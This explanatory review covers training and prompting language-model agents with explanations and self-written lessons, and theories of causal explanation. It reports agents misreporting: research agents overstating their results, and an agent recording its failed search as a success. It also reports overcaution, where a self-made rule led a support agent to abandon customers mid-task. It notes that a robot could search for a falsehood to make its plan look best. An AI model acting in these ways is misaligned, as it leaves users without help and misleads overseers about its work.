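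Both the wording of the feedback and the token-by-token blame seem to have contributed. When the researchers averaged the advantages over each attempt, so that every token got the same value again, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by less. The kind of feedback also mattered. In shorter runs, the model reached 39.9% with only error messages and test results, 42.6% with only a successful attempt of its own, and 48.3% with both.

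SDPO can also work without written feedback, because a successful attempt from the same group can serve as feedback for the failed ones. With this approach, SDPO averaged 70.2% on science questions and tasks that required calling software tools, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback, however, and it did worse than GRPO with a model of only 1.5 billion weights.

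### The same problems twice

The programming result is much weaker evidence than it first appeared. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that training used all 131 problems with half of each problem's tests removed, and evaluation used the same problems with all their tests. A model could therefore score well by learning solutions to those particular problems.

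In October 2026, they repeated the experiment with half the problems held out. These are the changes in accuracy on the held-out problems after 200 training steps, in percentage points:

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO still improved all three models by about 17 or 18 points on the problems they had trained on, even when the tests were new. A program that passes one half of a problem's tests is usually correct and passes the other half too. The models had learned to solve those problems without getting better at programming contests in general.

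The results on science questions were different, because both teams tested models on questions they had not trained on. Adhinarta and colleagues found that SDPO raised average accuracy across four sciences and tool use from 49.6% to 66.1%, about as much as GRPO, which reached 67.0%, and often did so faster. But training on one science with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, whereas GRPO raised it slightly. SDPO is therefore a quick way to specialise a small model when some loss of accuracy in other subjects is acceptable.

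### Why the blame goes wrong

By then, researchers had already found several faults in the method. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, argue that SDPO assigns blame too locally. Suppose the first line of a program commits it to an approach that causes trouble thirty lines later. At each position, SDPO compares the token probabilities with and without the feedback, taking the earlier tokens as given. If the first line is just as probable with the feedback as without it, it gets no blame, however much the probabilities differ later. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can reduce the reward, using a two-step problem in which learning with local blame settles at an average reward of 1/3, while learning that counts later disagreement reaches 2/5.

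They also show that moving a model towards a better set of answers can make it worse. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer 5% of the time, a mediocre one 80% and a bad one 15%, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, for an average reward of 0.45. With feedback, it would give these answers 60%, 10% and 30% of the time, raising the average to 0.65. The biggest difference is in the mediocre answers, which the model gives too often, so a small idealised update cuts those from 80% to about 74%. The share of excellent answers rises to about 7%, but the share of bad ones rises to about 18%, and the average reward falls slightly, to 0.445.

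Their alternative, DistIL, passes later disagreement back to the earlier tokens that led to it and measures the gap between the two distributions in a way that, under certain assumptions, avoids the second problem. On the four sciences, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1% with DistIL and 73.0% with SDPO, while Olmo averaged 71.9% with DistIL and 68.8% with SDPO. The difference was smaller on LiveCodeBench, where DistIL scored 48.2% and SDPO 46.7%.

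Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, raised another objection in May. Under an assumption about how the model's probabilities fit together, SDPO's advantages for the tokens in an attempt add up to

log [ P(feedback | problem, attempt) / P(feedback | problem) ]

This measures how much the attempt helps predict the feedback. An attempt can help by addressing the problem at hand, or by using stock phrases that tend to accompany such feedback whatever the problem. In an attempt at a problem about binary strings, the word `import` and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" got as much credit as the choice of algorithm.

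Shen and colleagues detect such tokens by replacing the problem with a different one while keeping the attempt and the feedback. If a token is still likely, it probably has little to do with the original problem. Their correction, CREDIT, subtracts from each token's advantage a tenth of the logarithm of its probability under the swapped problem. Suppose feedback raises the probability of two tokens from 0.6 to 0.9, so SDPO gives each an advantage of 0.41. Under the swapped problem, `import` keeps its probability of 0.9, but "swap", a word specific to the original problem, drops to 0.01. The corrected advantages are 0.42 for `import` and 0.87 for "swap".

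CREDIT added only about 1% to the training time. It raised the average score on science and tool use from 66.0% to 67.0% for Qwen3-8B, and from 63.8% to 68.2% for Olmo. Most gains on individual subjects were much smaller than the uncertainty, typically 5 to 12 points either way. A stronger correction made the results worse. On LiveCodeBench, CREDIT scored 49.8% and SDPO 48.1%. Shen and colleagues used the original test procedure, and Agrawal and colleagues appear to have done the same, so neither coding result shows an improvement on new problems.

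Adhinarta and colleagues later ran a simpler check on a related method for mathematics, in which the model sees a reference solution instead of feedback. When they trained Qwen3-8B with solutions to different problems, it averaged 65.1% on three competitions, compared with 65.0% with the right solutions and 65.3% with none. It had started at 63.1%, so training helped a little, but the explanations did not contribute to the gain. In Lampinen's rooms, by contrast, irrelevant sentences gave no benefit, which is good evidence that the agents were learning from what the sentences said.

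A model that has already seen the answer also has no need to reconsider, so it gives low probabilities to words like "wait" and "maybe". Training then discourages these words in a model that has not seen the answer and may need to reconsider. Hübotter and colleagues presented the shorter reasoning as an advantage, with some justification. On one chemistry question, the model trained with GRPO repeated itself for 5,549 tokens and got the answer wrong, while the one trained with SDPO answered correctly in 764. But *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of more recent work on mathematics, describes losses of up to 17% in models that rely on long reasoning. In another study it cites, a model became more reliable at its usual approach but worse at finding others. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, while its chance of solving a problem at least once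 in sixteen attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%.

The remedy may be to show the model less, or to show it something more specific. Robert and Qader report a comparison by Kara and Ersoy in which a critic copied the correct steps of the model's attempt word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. This critique beat a reference solution by 5.27 points and GRPO by 16.11. It changed the model's probabilities mainly at the mistakes, while a reference solution changed them everywhere, even where the model's reasoning had been right. This fits Lampinen's finding that explanations should be about what the learner did.

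Another option is to use feedback only when rewards are useless. *I-SDPO* (2026) trains on feedback while every attempt at a problem fails, and switches to ordinary rewards once some succeed. On science questions it averaged 70.31%, 4.57 points better than SDPO alone, though the test covered only one model and one benchmark. For agents that search for information, even useful feedback may not be enough. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) finds that such agents often did better with feedback in their prompts, but that training did not reliably preserve the improvement once the feedback was removed.

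### Explanations from outside

Rörbeck wanted explanations to guide an *autonomous* learner, but in these experiments the learner always had help. Lampinen's environment had access to the rule and generated the sentences. Song's critic had nearly thirty times as many weights as the model it criticised. SDPO relied on human-written tests and a Python interpreter that identified the failing line. Even when it used the model's own solutions as feedback, something else had to check which were correct. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) argues that such checking is unnecessary, but notes that the earlier methods it discusses all gave the model either the true answer or information checked against it.

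In SDPO, the network itself has to work out which tokens to change. An error message may report a division by zero on line 73, but the mistake could be a choice much earlier in the program that let the zero through. Working this out is credit assignment, though the result is a list of numbers rather than an explanation. A large negative number means that the model would now write something else at that point. It doesn't establish that the token caused the failure. Testing that would require changing the token and running the program again, much as Debrief reran its pilot's decisions with one fact removed.

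The best evidence that the model adds something of its own comes from problems it could almost never solve. Hübotter and colleagues selected nine programming problems on which 64 attempts had less than a 3% chance of producing a solution, and trained the model on one problem at a time. At first, it almost never found a solution, even with feedback in its prompt. When trained repeatedly on the feedback from its own failures, it found one within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% when it simply kept trying and 35.6% when the feedback was kept in the conversation. The objection about reusing problems does not apply here, because the aim was to solve those problems. But the model still needed an environment that could provide feedback on what had gone wrong.

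Training on outside explanations can also make a learner less dependent on them. After training on the large critic's comments, Song's model could critique its own answers and improve them over a few rounds without the critic. Lampinen's agents with the magic wand went further. They received no explanations during the test and had to discover which feature mattered by changing objects and watching for rewards. This is close to what Rörbeck had in mind, though only within one very simple world. But the agents had learned to do this from many explanations, supplied by an environment that already contained the answer.

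## Lessons that AI agents write from their own failures

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using software tools. One agent had to order a craft kit, move a dinner to another day, email the guests about the change and delete some saved properties. It tried to email "Sergei Kuznetsov" by name instead of using an email address, and got an error. It then looked up the addresses and sent the email, but the test still counted the task as a failure. Afterwards the agent noted that in future tasks it should look up people's email addresses first if it has only their names.

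The note comes from Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*. Training on feedback changes a network's weights, but here the weights stay the same and the explanation remains ordinary text. Most systems of this kind follow the same loop:

1. The agent attempts a task, and the system records each step.
2. The agent rereads the record and diagnoses what went wrong.
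3. It turns the diagnosis into a lesson.
4. The system stores the lesson.
5. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves lessons that look relevant and adds them to the agent's prompt.
6. The agent attempts the new task with those lessons in view.

The approach goes back to Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues published in 2023. A Reflexion agent criticises its own attempt in words and rereads the criticism before trying again. Its successors include ACE, which keeps revising a "playbook" of advice, and ReasoningBank, which extracts short strategies from both successes and failures and selects some for each new task.

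The diagnosis in the email example is doubtful. The agent blamed the failed email, but it had already corrected that mistake, so the task may have failed for another reason. The advice happens to be sensible, but a wrong diagnosis can just as easily produce bad advice, which the agent may then follow for a long time.

### Learning from failure alone

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, tested whether agents can learn from failures alone. They used ten language models, from small open ones to GPT-5.6 Sol, and four kinds of task: handling objects in a text-based house, customer service, online shopping and using websites. For each model, they collected tasks it had failed in all three attempts.

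The model then worked through these tasks one at a time, starting without any lessons. Its stock of lessons *S* changed after attempt *t* as follows:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ if the attempt succeeded

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, τₜ) if the attempt failed

Here τₜ is the record of the attempt, and *U* is the procedure that writes and revises lessons. The researchers tried three such procedures: ReasoningBank, SkillOpt and Evo-Harness. SkillOpt edits a single document of instructions and keeps an edit only if it improves results on a separate set of tasks. Evo-Harness maintains general strategies along with instructions for particular kinds of task.

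The agents could see error messages and other responses from the environment, but they couldn't see their scores and didn't know that they were reviewing only failures. This makes the test harsh, because an agent that wrongly believes it succeeded will write a lesson about its success.

The researchers had the agent retry each failed task right after it wrote a lesson from it, and they tested the agent at intervals on held-out tasks. On the websites, ReasoningBank agents solved between 3.5% and 15.4% of their failed tasks on retry, depending on the model and the site. But most of them finished with held-out scores no higher than they had started with. For example, the success rate of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from 25.9% to 7.4% on a discussion forum.

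That is a fall from seven tasks to two, out of only 27, and the agents attempted each held-out task once, so many of the smaller changes could be chance. A few agents also improved. In online shopping, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 21.6% to 32.2% of the maximum score with SkillOpt, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 31.1% to 23.8% with Evo-Harness. The evidence for a gap between repairing old failures and succeeding at new tasks is how often it appeared across models, procedures and kinds of task. The gap remained when the researchers increased the number of household tasks to 800 for three of the models.

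### Wrong causes and bad advice

Three people then checked the lessons that Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.6 Sol had written, comparing each with the attempt it came from. They found four kinds of error, and a single update to the lessons could contain several.

| Error | Example | Share of reviewed updates |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting something that contributed to the failure | Recommending a slow search that had used up the agent's time | 19.7% to 43.8% |
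| Missing the real cause or blaming something else | Overlooking that the agent had opened the wrong page | 24.6% to 53.2% |
| Dropping a condition | Telling the agent to leave every page of search results, when it only had to do so before searching again | 19.5% to 35.1% |
| Giving harmful instructions | Telling the agent to give up after three failed explanations | 23.0% to 43.2% |

The slow search came from a task in which the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It spent its first 20 steps on ten drawers, then found the statue on the first shelf. It left the statue there and kept searching for the lamp until it ran out of steps. In its lesson, the agent praised the search as systematic and advised future agents to finish with one type of container before trying another.

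In the wrong-page case, the agent had to open a shop's "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" category. It opened "Racks, Shelves & Drawers", in a different department, and decided that this was close enough. Its lesson was to confirm the category by checking the labels on the page, but it had already checked them and read them correctly. It needed a lesson about matching the exact name.

The rule about giving up shows how a bad lesson can spread. It came from a single phone-support conversation, and it was to transfer the customer to a human after three failed explanations. In a later conversation, a customer asked exactly which buttons to press. The agent was about to explain, but then cited the rule and transferred the call with six required actions still undone. In another, the agent told the customer to look in the phone's menus for "run_speed_test", an internal name that appears in no menu, and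 applied the rule again when the customer couldn't find it. Zhao and colleagues did not rerun these conversations without the rule, so they can't be sure the agent would otherwise have succeeded.

People who have to explain examples also overgeneralise, but agents have a further problem. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent-Reflex* that the same model makes the failed attempt and criticises it, so it rarely questions a tool result that looks fine but is wrong.

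In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested two older models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, using 1,821 recorded attempts, each with notes on what had gone wrong. Both models could tell whether an attempt had room for improvement about 94% of the time, but they also found the right steps and gave the right cause in fewer than 30% of cases.

Getting the cause right seems to matter a great deal. Agents avoided repeating the same kind of mistake 48.5% of the time after a fully correct diagnosis, compared with 37.3% otherwise. The published figures also imply that the rate was only about 21% when agents correctly identified where they went wrong but gave the wrong cause. An agent that knows where it went wrong but not why may well be worse off than one that knows neither. Some of these differences could arise because mistakes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to avoid.

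### Correct lessons that do not carry over

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that better diagnosis would not be enough. They deleted every lesson that their reviewers had not confirmed as correct, then tested the agents again in five combinations of model, procedure and kind of task. Agents became slightly better at retrying old tasks in all five, but on held-out tasks, four of the five scored no higher than an agent without lessons. The remaining lessons were correct but too specific to the steps of the task they came from.

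An agent can avoid a past mistake and still fail its task. In Huang and colleagues' tests on text adventure games, a memory system called ReMem raised the rate at which Qwen3-32B avoided earlier mistakes from 30.1% to 43.1%, but the model's score rose only from 23.5% to 23.8%. Similarly, a robot arm that has learned not to grab an object while already holding one still has to plan the other steps needed to move a sphere.

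Agents learned more from successes than from failures, perhaps because a successful attempt contains a whole plan that works. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B tasks it had solved in all three attempts and let it write lessons only from successful attempts. Its held-out scores improved more than when it learned from failures. A mixture of successes and failures also helped, though generally less. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the successes came from different and easier tasks.

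Giving the agent more information about its failures helped less. In one version, it received the official verdict on each attempt, sometimes including the exact action it should have taken. In another, it could return to the environment for ten more turns to investigate the failure and try corrections. Both versions improved held-out scores a little, and allowing twenty turns instead of ten added only a little more.

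People seem to be better at this kind of learning. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, had people and agents play three games repeatedly. In Othello, for example, beginners tend to choose the move that flips the most discs, which often leaves them with worse moves later. With practice, people shifted fairly steadily from such tempting moves to stronger ones, while the agents improved erratically and their gains often didn't last.

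### Do agents use their lessons at all?

A lesson may also fail to help because the agent ignores it. Some of the same researchers tested for this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, January 2026). They changed what an agent had stored and checked whether its behaviour changed too, much as researchers plant hints to test whether a chain of thought is faithful.

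Researchers tested four systems with 13 models. Some systems store full records of successful attempts as well as short lessons. When the researchers removed the records, or swapped them for records of unrelated tasks, success rates usually fell sharply. When they garbled the lessons, replaced them with irrelevant advice or filled the space with symbols like "%$#&", success rates hardly changed.

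ReasoningBank gives its agents only lessons, so they had no records to rely on instead. Removing the lessons lowered the agents' success rate on all four groups of website tasks, but replacing them with nonsense made little difference. Some of the benefit apparently came from having a block of text there, whatever it contained. An agent that does better with lessons than without them has therefore not necessarily learned from their content. To show that it has, researchers also need to test it with meaningless lessons.

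The researchers suggest several reasons: many lessons are too vague to act on, models give more weight to the current task than to advice at the top of the prompt, and on factual questions a model may already have enough information to answer without advice.

But lessons sometimes do affect an agent's behavior, as when the phone-support agent cited its rule and transferred the call. The January study also looked at tasks that an agent had solved without lessons but failed with them. For Qwen3-32B on a shopping site, 79.2% of these failures happened because the lessons had distracted it from what the user wanted.

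### Showing a lesson only when it applies

Keeping lessons out of the agent's prompt until it needs them can reduce such distractions. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, give the example of a lesson to broaden a search when repeated searches find nothing relevant. This is good advice for a stuck agent, but an agent that has just found the right product should buy it. One agent with several such lessons from ACE in its prompt found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

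On average, the lessons about failures in ACE's playbook did more harm when they didn't apply than good when they did. When Ji and colleagues removed those lessons and left the rest, the average reward on WebShop, a simulated online shop, rose from 0.335 to 0.391, where 1 is a perfect purchase. On a second set of web tasks, the share of steps completed rose from 0.562 to 0.643.

Deleting them also loses the good they did. Sentry, the system that Ji and colleagues built, keeps the lessons but stores them outside the agent's prompt. It works as follows:

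1. It examines the agent's last five steps. If the agent has tried an action that the environment can't carry out, Sentry asks for a corrected one.
2. If the agent is going round in circles or making claims that its observations don't support, Sentry diagnoses the type of failure.
3. It retrieves up to five lessons for that type of failure and uses them to advise the agent on its next step.
4. After ten more steps, it checks whether the agent has recovered. Only then does it store a new lesson.

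The researchers stopped agents at 200 points where Sentry had found a failure of the second kind, then resumed from each point both with and without the advice. Agents recovered in 60.5% of cases with it and 33.5% without it. Final scores improved in 74 cases, got worse in 25 and stayed the same in 101. Sentry's own model judged whether an agent had recovered, but human reviewers agreed with 81.8% of the judgements they checked.

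This experiment tested the lessons together with the diagnosis and some general advice. A separate comparison on held-out WebShop tasks measured the effect of the lessons alone. Sentry scored 0.251 without stored lessons and 0.364 when it could retrieve them after a matching failure. When the researchers also put the full set permanently in the agent's prompt, the score fell to 0.296. The lessons were identical, so the drop came from showing them all the time.

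Sentry's lessons helped on new tasks, while those in the failure-only experiment mostly did not, possibly in part because each Sentry lesson describes both a failure and a correction that worked. The main tests used a fairly weak model, Qwen3.5-9B, which often gets stuck. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, also benefited on the two sets of tasks where the researchers tried it.

### When lessons from failure did help

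The system that produced the email note also produced the strongest result in favour of learning from failures. Allard and colleagues tested it on Gaia2, a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. GPT-5-mini wrote lessons from 244 tasks, then attempted 76 new ones three times each. It succeeded 48.3% of the time without lessons, 49.9% with lessons from successes and 58.9% with lessons from failures.

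Most of the gain came from tasks that required finding information, where failures could rule out poor ways of searching. On these tasks, lessons from failures raised the number of successes from 45 to 57 of 84 attempts (53.6% to 67.9%). On tasks that required a series of actions, lessons from successes led to a slightly higher success rate than lessons from failures (52.1% against 50.0%).

This seems to contradict the failure-only experiment, but the conditions were much easier in several ways:

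- The agent knew whether it had succeeded. When it had to judge for itself, it was right only 70% of the time. With lessons from both successes and failures, its success rate on new tasks then dropped from 56.1% to 51.2%.
- The new tasks had different contacts, files and events but the same apps. A lesson about how the email tool behaves was therefore still true.
- Each lesson stated when it applied and what to do. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, chose 20 of them for each new task.
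- The agent finished collecting lessons before it used any. When it used them along the way, as the agents in the failure-only experiment did, lessons from failures gave a success rate of 54.3% instead of 58.9%.

The source tasks were also ordinary, and the agent could solve many of them, whereas Zhao and colleagues had deliberately chosen tasks that the model failed every time. An agent has less to explain when it fails at a task it can nearly do.

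The benefit almost disappeared under less favourable conditions. Allard and colleagues also tried their system on customer service tasks, using an earlier version of the test from the failure-only experiment. Overall success rose only from 36.7% to 38.0%, and it fell slightly on phone support, where the agent has to guide a customer through the repair.

### Agents' accounts of their own experiments

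A research agent follows a longer version of the same loop. It runs an experiment, writes down what it found and uses that account to choose the next one. If the account is too favourable, the agent may build on an idea that doesn't work.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training method that would improve a model as much as SDPO, a recent method by human researchers that the agents had never seen. SDPO trains a model on feedback about its own mistakes. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but the best achieved only 15% of SDPO's improvement. The agents' write-ups overstated their results.

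Epoch AI could see this because it had SDPO for comparison. Much research has no such comparison, as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out. In the two case studies it discusses, agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. It would have been harder to tell that the work fell short from the agents' own reports alone.

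The agent with the statue had the same problem on a small scale. It failed its task but recorded a successful search. In both cases, the explanation needed a check that did not depend on the agent's own opinion of its work.

### What a lesson needs

After failing to grab a sphere because its hand was full, a robot arm might store this lesson: "The grab failed because the hand was full. If the hand is holding something else, release it before grabbing." The lesson needs to identify the right cause. If it attributed the failure to the sphere's weight, the arm would keep trying to grab with a full hand. The lesson also needs to include the condition, because an arm following the rule "always release" would drop the sphere on the way to its destination.

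The arm can check the lesson by releasing the cube and trying again. When Ji and colleagues removed such checks from Sentry, so that it stored lessons without first confirming that the agent had recovered, its average WebShop reward fell from 0.468 to 0.343.

Sentry's reward fell to 0.316 when it retrieved lessons without matching them to the failure. The timing of advice mattered even more. When Sentry gave advice at regular intervals, whether or not anything had gone wrong, the reward fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 the agent achieved without help.

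AERA, the system that learns small causal models, automatically checks whether a model applies before using it, so it handles conditions and timing in the same step. At each step of a task that may take hundreds, a language model has to read the condition, remember it and judge whether it holds.

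## From explanation to plan, prediction and justification

A robot arm that knows why its grab failed can use that knowledge for more than avoiding the same mistake. Written as an equation, the lesson is

H = C × P × E

Here C is 1 if the hand receives the command to grab, P is 1 if the hand is where the object is, E is 1 if the hand is empty, and H is 1 if the hand ends up holding the object. Each is 0 otherwise.

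Suppose the hand is at the sphere but still holding a cube. Run forwards, the equation predicts that a grab will fail, because E is 0. Run backwards from the goal H = 1, it requires all three conditions, so the arm plans to release the cube first. If an onlooker asks why the arm releases the cube, the equation and the observation that the hand is full justify the step. AERA's two-sided models also work in both directions. Thórisson defines a model partly by these uses, as a structure that can answer questions about something, including how to predict it, explain it and achieve goals that involve it.

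Prediction is the least demanding of the three. Halpern and Pearl point out in *Causes and Explanations* that the height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but it sounds absurd to say that the shadow explains the height. Yet anyone who knows the angle of the sun can calculate the height from the shadow. The calculation gives a good prediction but is useless for planning how to make the pole taller, because the shadow lengthens every evening while the pole stays the same height. A system that has learned only which things occur together may therefore predict well but plan badly.

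### What the listener already knows

Halpern and Pearl also define when a fact counts as an explanation, which depends on what the person asking already knows. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after working for years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows what asbestos does to the lungs, but not where he worked, needs to hear about his job, while someone who already knows about his job needs to hear what asbestos fibres do to the lungs.

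Their definition uses a set of equations like the one for grabbing. A *context* settles everything that the equations leave open, so each context is one complete way things might have been. Let K be the set of contexts that the listener considers possible. A fact X then explains an event, relative to K, if it meets four conditions:

- The event happens in every context in K. The listener already accepts that it happened.
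- In every context in K where X is true, X is a sufficient cause of the event, meaning a cause that may still include superfluous details.
- X contains nothing superfluous. No part of it would meet the second condition alone.
- X is false in at least one context in K and true in at least one other. The listener doesn't know it yet but considers it possible.

Halpern and Pearl apply this to a forest fire. Two arsonists may each have dropped a match, and the forest is damp enough that one match would have gone out. Lightning could also have burned it down. An investigator has narrowed the possibilities to three:

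| Context | First arsonist dropped a match | Second arsonist dropped a match | Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |

"The first arsonist dropped a match" doesn't explain the fire to this investigator, because it is true in context 1, where lightning caused the fire. "Both dropped matches" is true only in context 3, where the matches did cause the fire, so it meets all four conditions. In a drier forest, where one match is enough, either arsonist's match alone would be an explanation. If the investigator already knew that context 3 was the real one, nothing would count as an explanation, because they would have nothing left to learn.

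The basic definition doesn't require X to be true. If lightning burned the forest, "both dropped matches" still qualifies as an explanation, since the investigator considers it possible and would accept it as a cause. Halpern and Pearl note that this requirement is easy to add. It matters a great deal for a machine that explains itself, because without it a plausible explanation can meet the definition without being faithful.

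Many everyday explanations meet the conditions only in part. Victoria has a tan, and a friend explains that she went to the Canary Islands. This could fail as a cause, since it may have rained there all week while she got her tan from a salon. Halpern and Pearl call it a *partial explanation* and measure its goodness as

goodness = P(X caused the event | X is true)

If the listener thinks there is a 90% chance that the islands were sunny, given the tan and the trip, the goodness is 0.9. "She went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny" scores 1 but is less likely to be true than the trip alone, so the two aims conflict.

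Goodness isn't enough to make an explanation satisfying either. If the investigator isn't quite certain that there was oxygen in the forest, "there was oxygen" is a very good partial explanation of the fire, but nobody would be satisfied with it. Gärdenfors measures *explanatory power* by how likely the event was given the explanation, judged before anyone knew that the event had happened. Forests always have oxygen but seldom burn, so oxygen has almost no explanatory power.

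*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adapts the definition to "why A and not B?" questions about an image classifier. The user already knows that the animal in a picture has eight eyes and no stinger, so an explanation should supply only the missing information. K is hard to determine in practice because a program would have to work out what its user considers possible, and people rarely list that when they ask a question.

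### A plan that can answer objections

In *Argument-Driven Planning & Autonomous Explanation Generation*, Eberding, Thompson and Thórisson (2024) want a system to produce explanations for its own use rather than for a listener, so that explaining and planning become the same activity. They use *assumption-based argumentation*, in which an argument consists of rules and assumptions that lead to a conclusion. One argument *attacks* another if its conclusion is the opposite of one of the other's assumptions.

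The system plans like this:

1. It starts from the goal and works backwards through its causal models until it has a chain of actions. This chain is the *proponent*.
2. It searches its own knowledge for anything that would contradict an assumption in the chain. Each such argument is an *opponent*.
3. It works backwards from each opponent as well, looking for a way to stop it. Whatever stops it is a *counterattack*, and becomes part of the plan.
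4. Once the plan has an answer to every attack the system can find, the system has a consistent set of arguments. Eberding and colleagues call this set an explanation.

For the robot arm, the proponent argument is to move to the sphere and grab it, which assumes that the grab will work. The attack is that the hand is full, and the counterattack is to release the cube.

By definition, an attack must contradict an assumption at the moment when the plan relies on it. For example, a full hand doesn't threaten the plan while the arm is still moving, as long as the hand is empty by the time of the grab.

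Their own example is an agent that has to avoid thirst. There is a water hole at the end of a path, so the agent sets off. On the way, it notices a dark shape on the ground, and it saw a snake nearby earlier. It throws a stone at the shape to see whether it moves. The arguments are:

| Argument | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| Without water, the agent will become thirsty | The goal of staying in a stable condition |
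| The path leads to the water hole, where the agent can drink | The argument about thirst |
| The dark shape may be the snake, which would block the way | The assumption that the agent can use the path |
| If the shape doesn't move when the stone lands, it isn't a snake | The assumption that the shape is a snake |

The answer to why the agent threw the stone can be read upwards from the last row. The agent threw it to test whether the shape was a snake, because a snake would have blocked the path, and without the path the agent would have gone thirsty. The answer to why it was staring at the shape starts one row higher. MYCIN's WHY command worked similarly, but this graph also records what could go wrong and how the plan deals with it.

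When the agent saw the shape, it only had to find an answer to the new attack, not plan again from the beginning. Eberding and colleagues suggest that a system could work out a large plan when it has plenty of time and then repair small parts of it in a hurry. It would already have some answers ready. The system works backwards from the goal before it considers its present situation, so the graph can include hazards that are not there yet.

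The stone is a less complete defence than it looks in the table. If the shape moves, the attack succeeds and the agent needs another way to get water. If a real snake stays still, the agent will conclude that the path is safe and walk into the snake. Eberding and colleagues accept that an explanation depends on the agent's experience, "including false or incomplete models of the world". Even if the agent can defend its plan against every attack it knows, the plan can fail because of one it has never met, such as a crocodile in the water hole.

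Only part of this existed as software in 2024. AERA could already chain backwards from a goal through causal models, and the researchers had adapted a program for drawing argument graphs to AERA's notation so that its viewer could display them. But AERA could not yet handle conflicting goals or competing ways of reaching the same goal, and argumentation was still being added. Such an agent could explain the stone but not why it preferred one water hole to another. Eberding and colleagues write that counterfactual questions "could be easily implemented", but they report no experiment. The water hole example only illustrates the method, so it does not show how large the graphs would become in a task with thousands of possible hazards.

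### Explaining a plan to someone who expected another one

An onlooker who sees the arm release the cube may be puzzled even with a full list of the reasons, because the onlooker has a different idea of how the arm works. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues based their method on this mismatch in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). They objected to treating explanation as a soliloquy, in which a planner presents its reasoning as though the listener shared all its knowledge.

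The method compares the robot's model of the task with the robot's estimate of the person's model. The robot's plan is the best available under its own model. An explanation is a set of changes to the person's model, and it is complete if the robot's plan is also the best under the changed model. The robot searches for the smallest complete explanation.

Suppose the onlooker doesn't know that the hand must be empty before it can grab. In the onlooker's model, the shortest plan has four steps: move, grab, move again and release. The arm's plan has five, because it releases the cube first. The explanation is the single statement "the hand has to be empty before it can grab". Adding this to the onlooker's model rules out the four-step plan and makes the five-step plan the shortest. The onlooker may also be wrong about the arm's top speed or the weight of the cube, but the explanation can leave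 these out if they don't affect which plan is best.

This is close to what Halpern and Pearl say about someone who knows of Johansson's job but not about asbestos, and so has the facts but lacks a piece of the causal model. It also answers a contrastive question without anyone having to state the foil, because the plan the onlooker expected follows from their own model.

The smallest explanation can stop working when the onlooker learns more about the robot. Suppose the arm can also swap two objects in one movement, but only if they have the same shape. An onlooker who hears about swapping but not about the restriction will again think that the arm wasted a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define longer explanations that no further fact from the robot's model can overturn. Finding either kind can take a lot of computing, because ten differences between the models allow 1,024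 possible sets of changes, and the robot may have to solve a planning problem to test each one.

The robot also has to guess what the person believes. If it guesses wrong, it explains something the person already knew and leaves out what they needed. The search itself also doesn't require the changes to be true. In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), Chakraborti and Kambhampati pointed out that a robot could use the same procedure to find a falsehood that makes its plan look best. The original method avoids this by taking every change from the robot's own model, which keeps the robot honest but passes on any mistakes in that model.

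### Predicting what the system will do next

Someone who understands a system should be able to predict what it will do in a case they haven't seen. Researchers can therefore test an explanation by checking whether it helps people make such predictions, without asking whether they like it.

A refused loan applicant, for example, might learn that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. She can then predict that the bank would lend to her sister, who earns £46,000 and has the same debt and payment record, but not what it would do for a neighbour who earns £60,000 and owes three times as much. With the bank's whole formula, she could predict both decisions. The attributions of −0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 from her own application wouldn't help her predict either, because they don't include the approval line or the weights.

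Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described two versions of the test in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In *forward simulation*, a person gets an input and an explanation and has to predict the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the output and has to say what change to the input would produce a different one. Later researchers often reversed the second version by changing the input themselves and asking the person to predict the new output.

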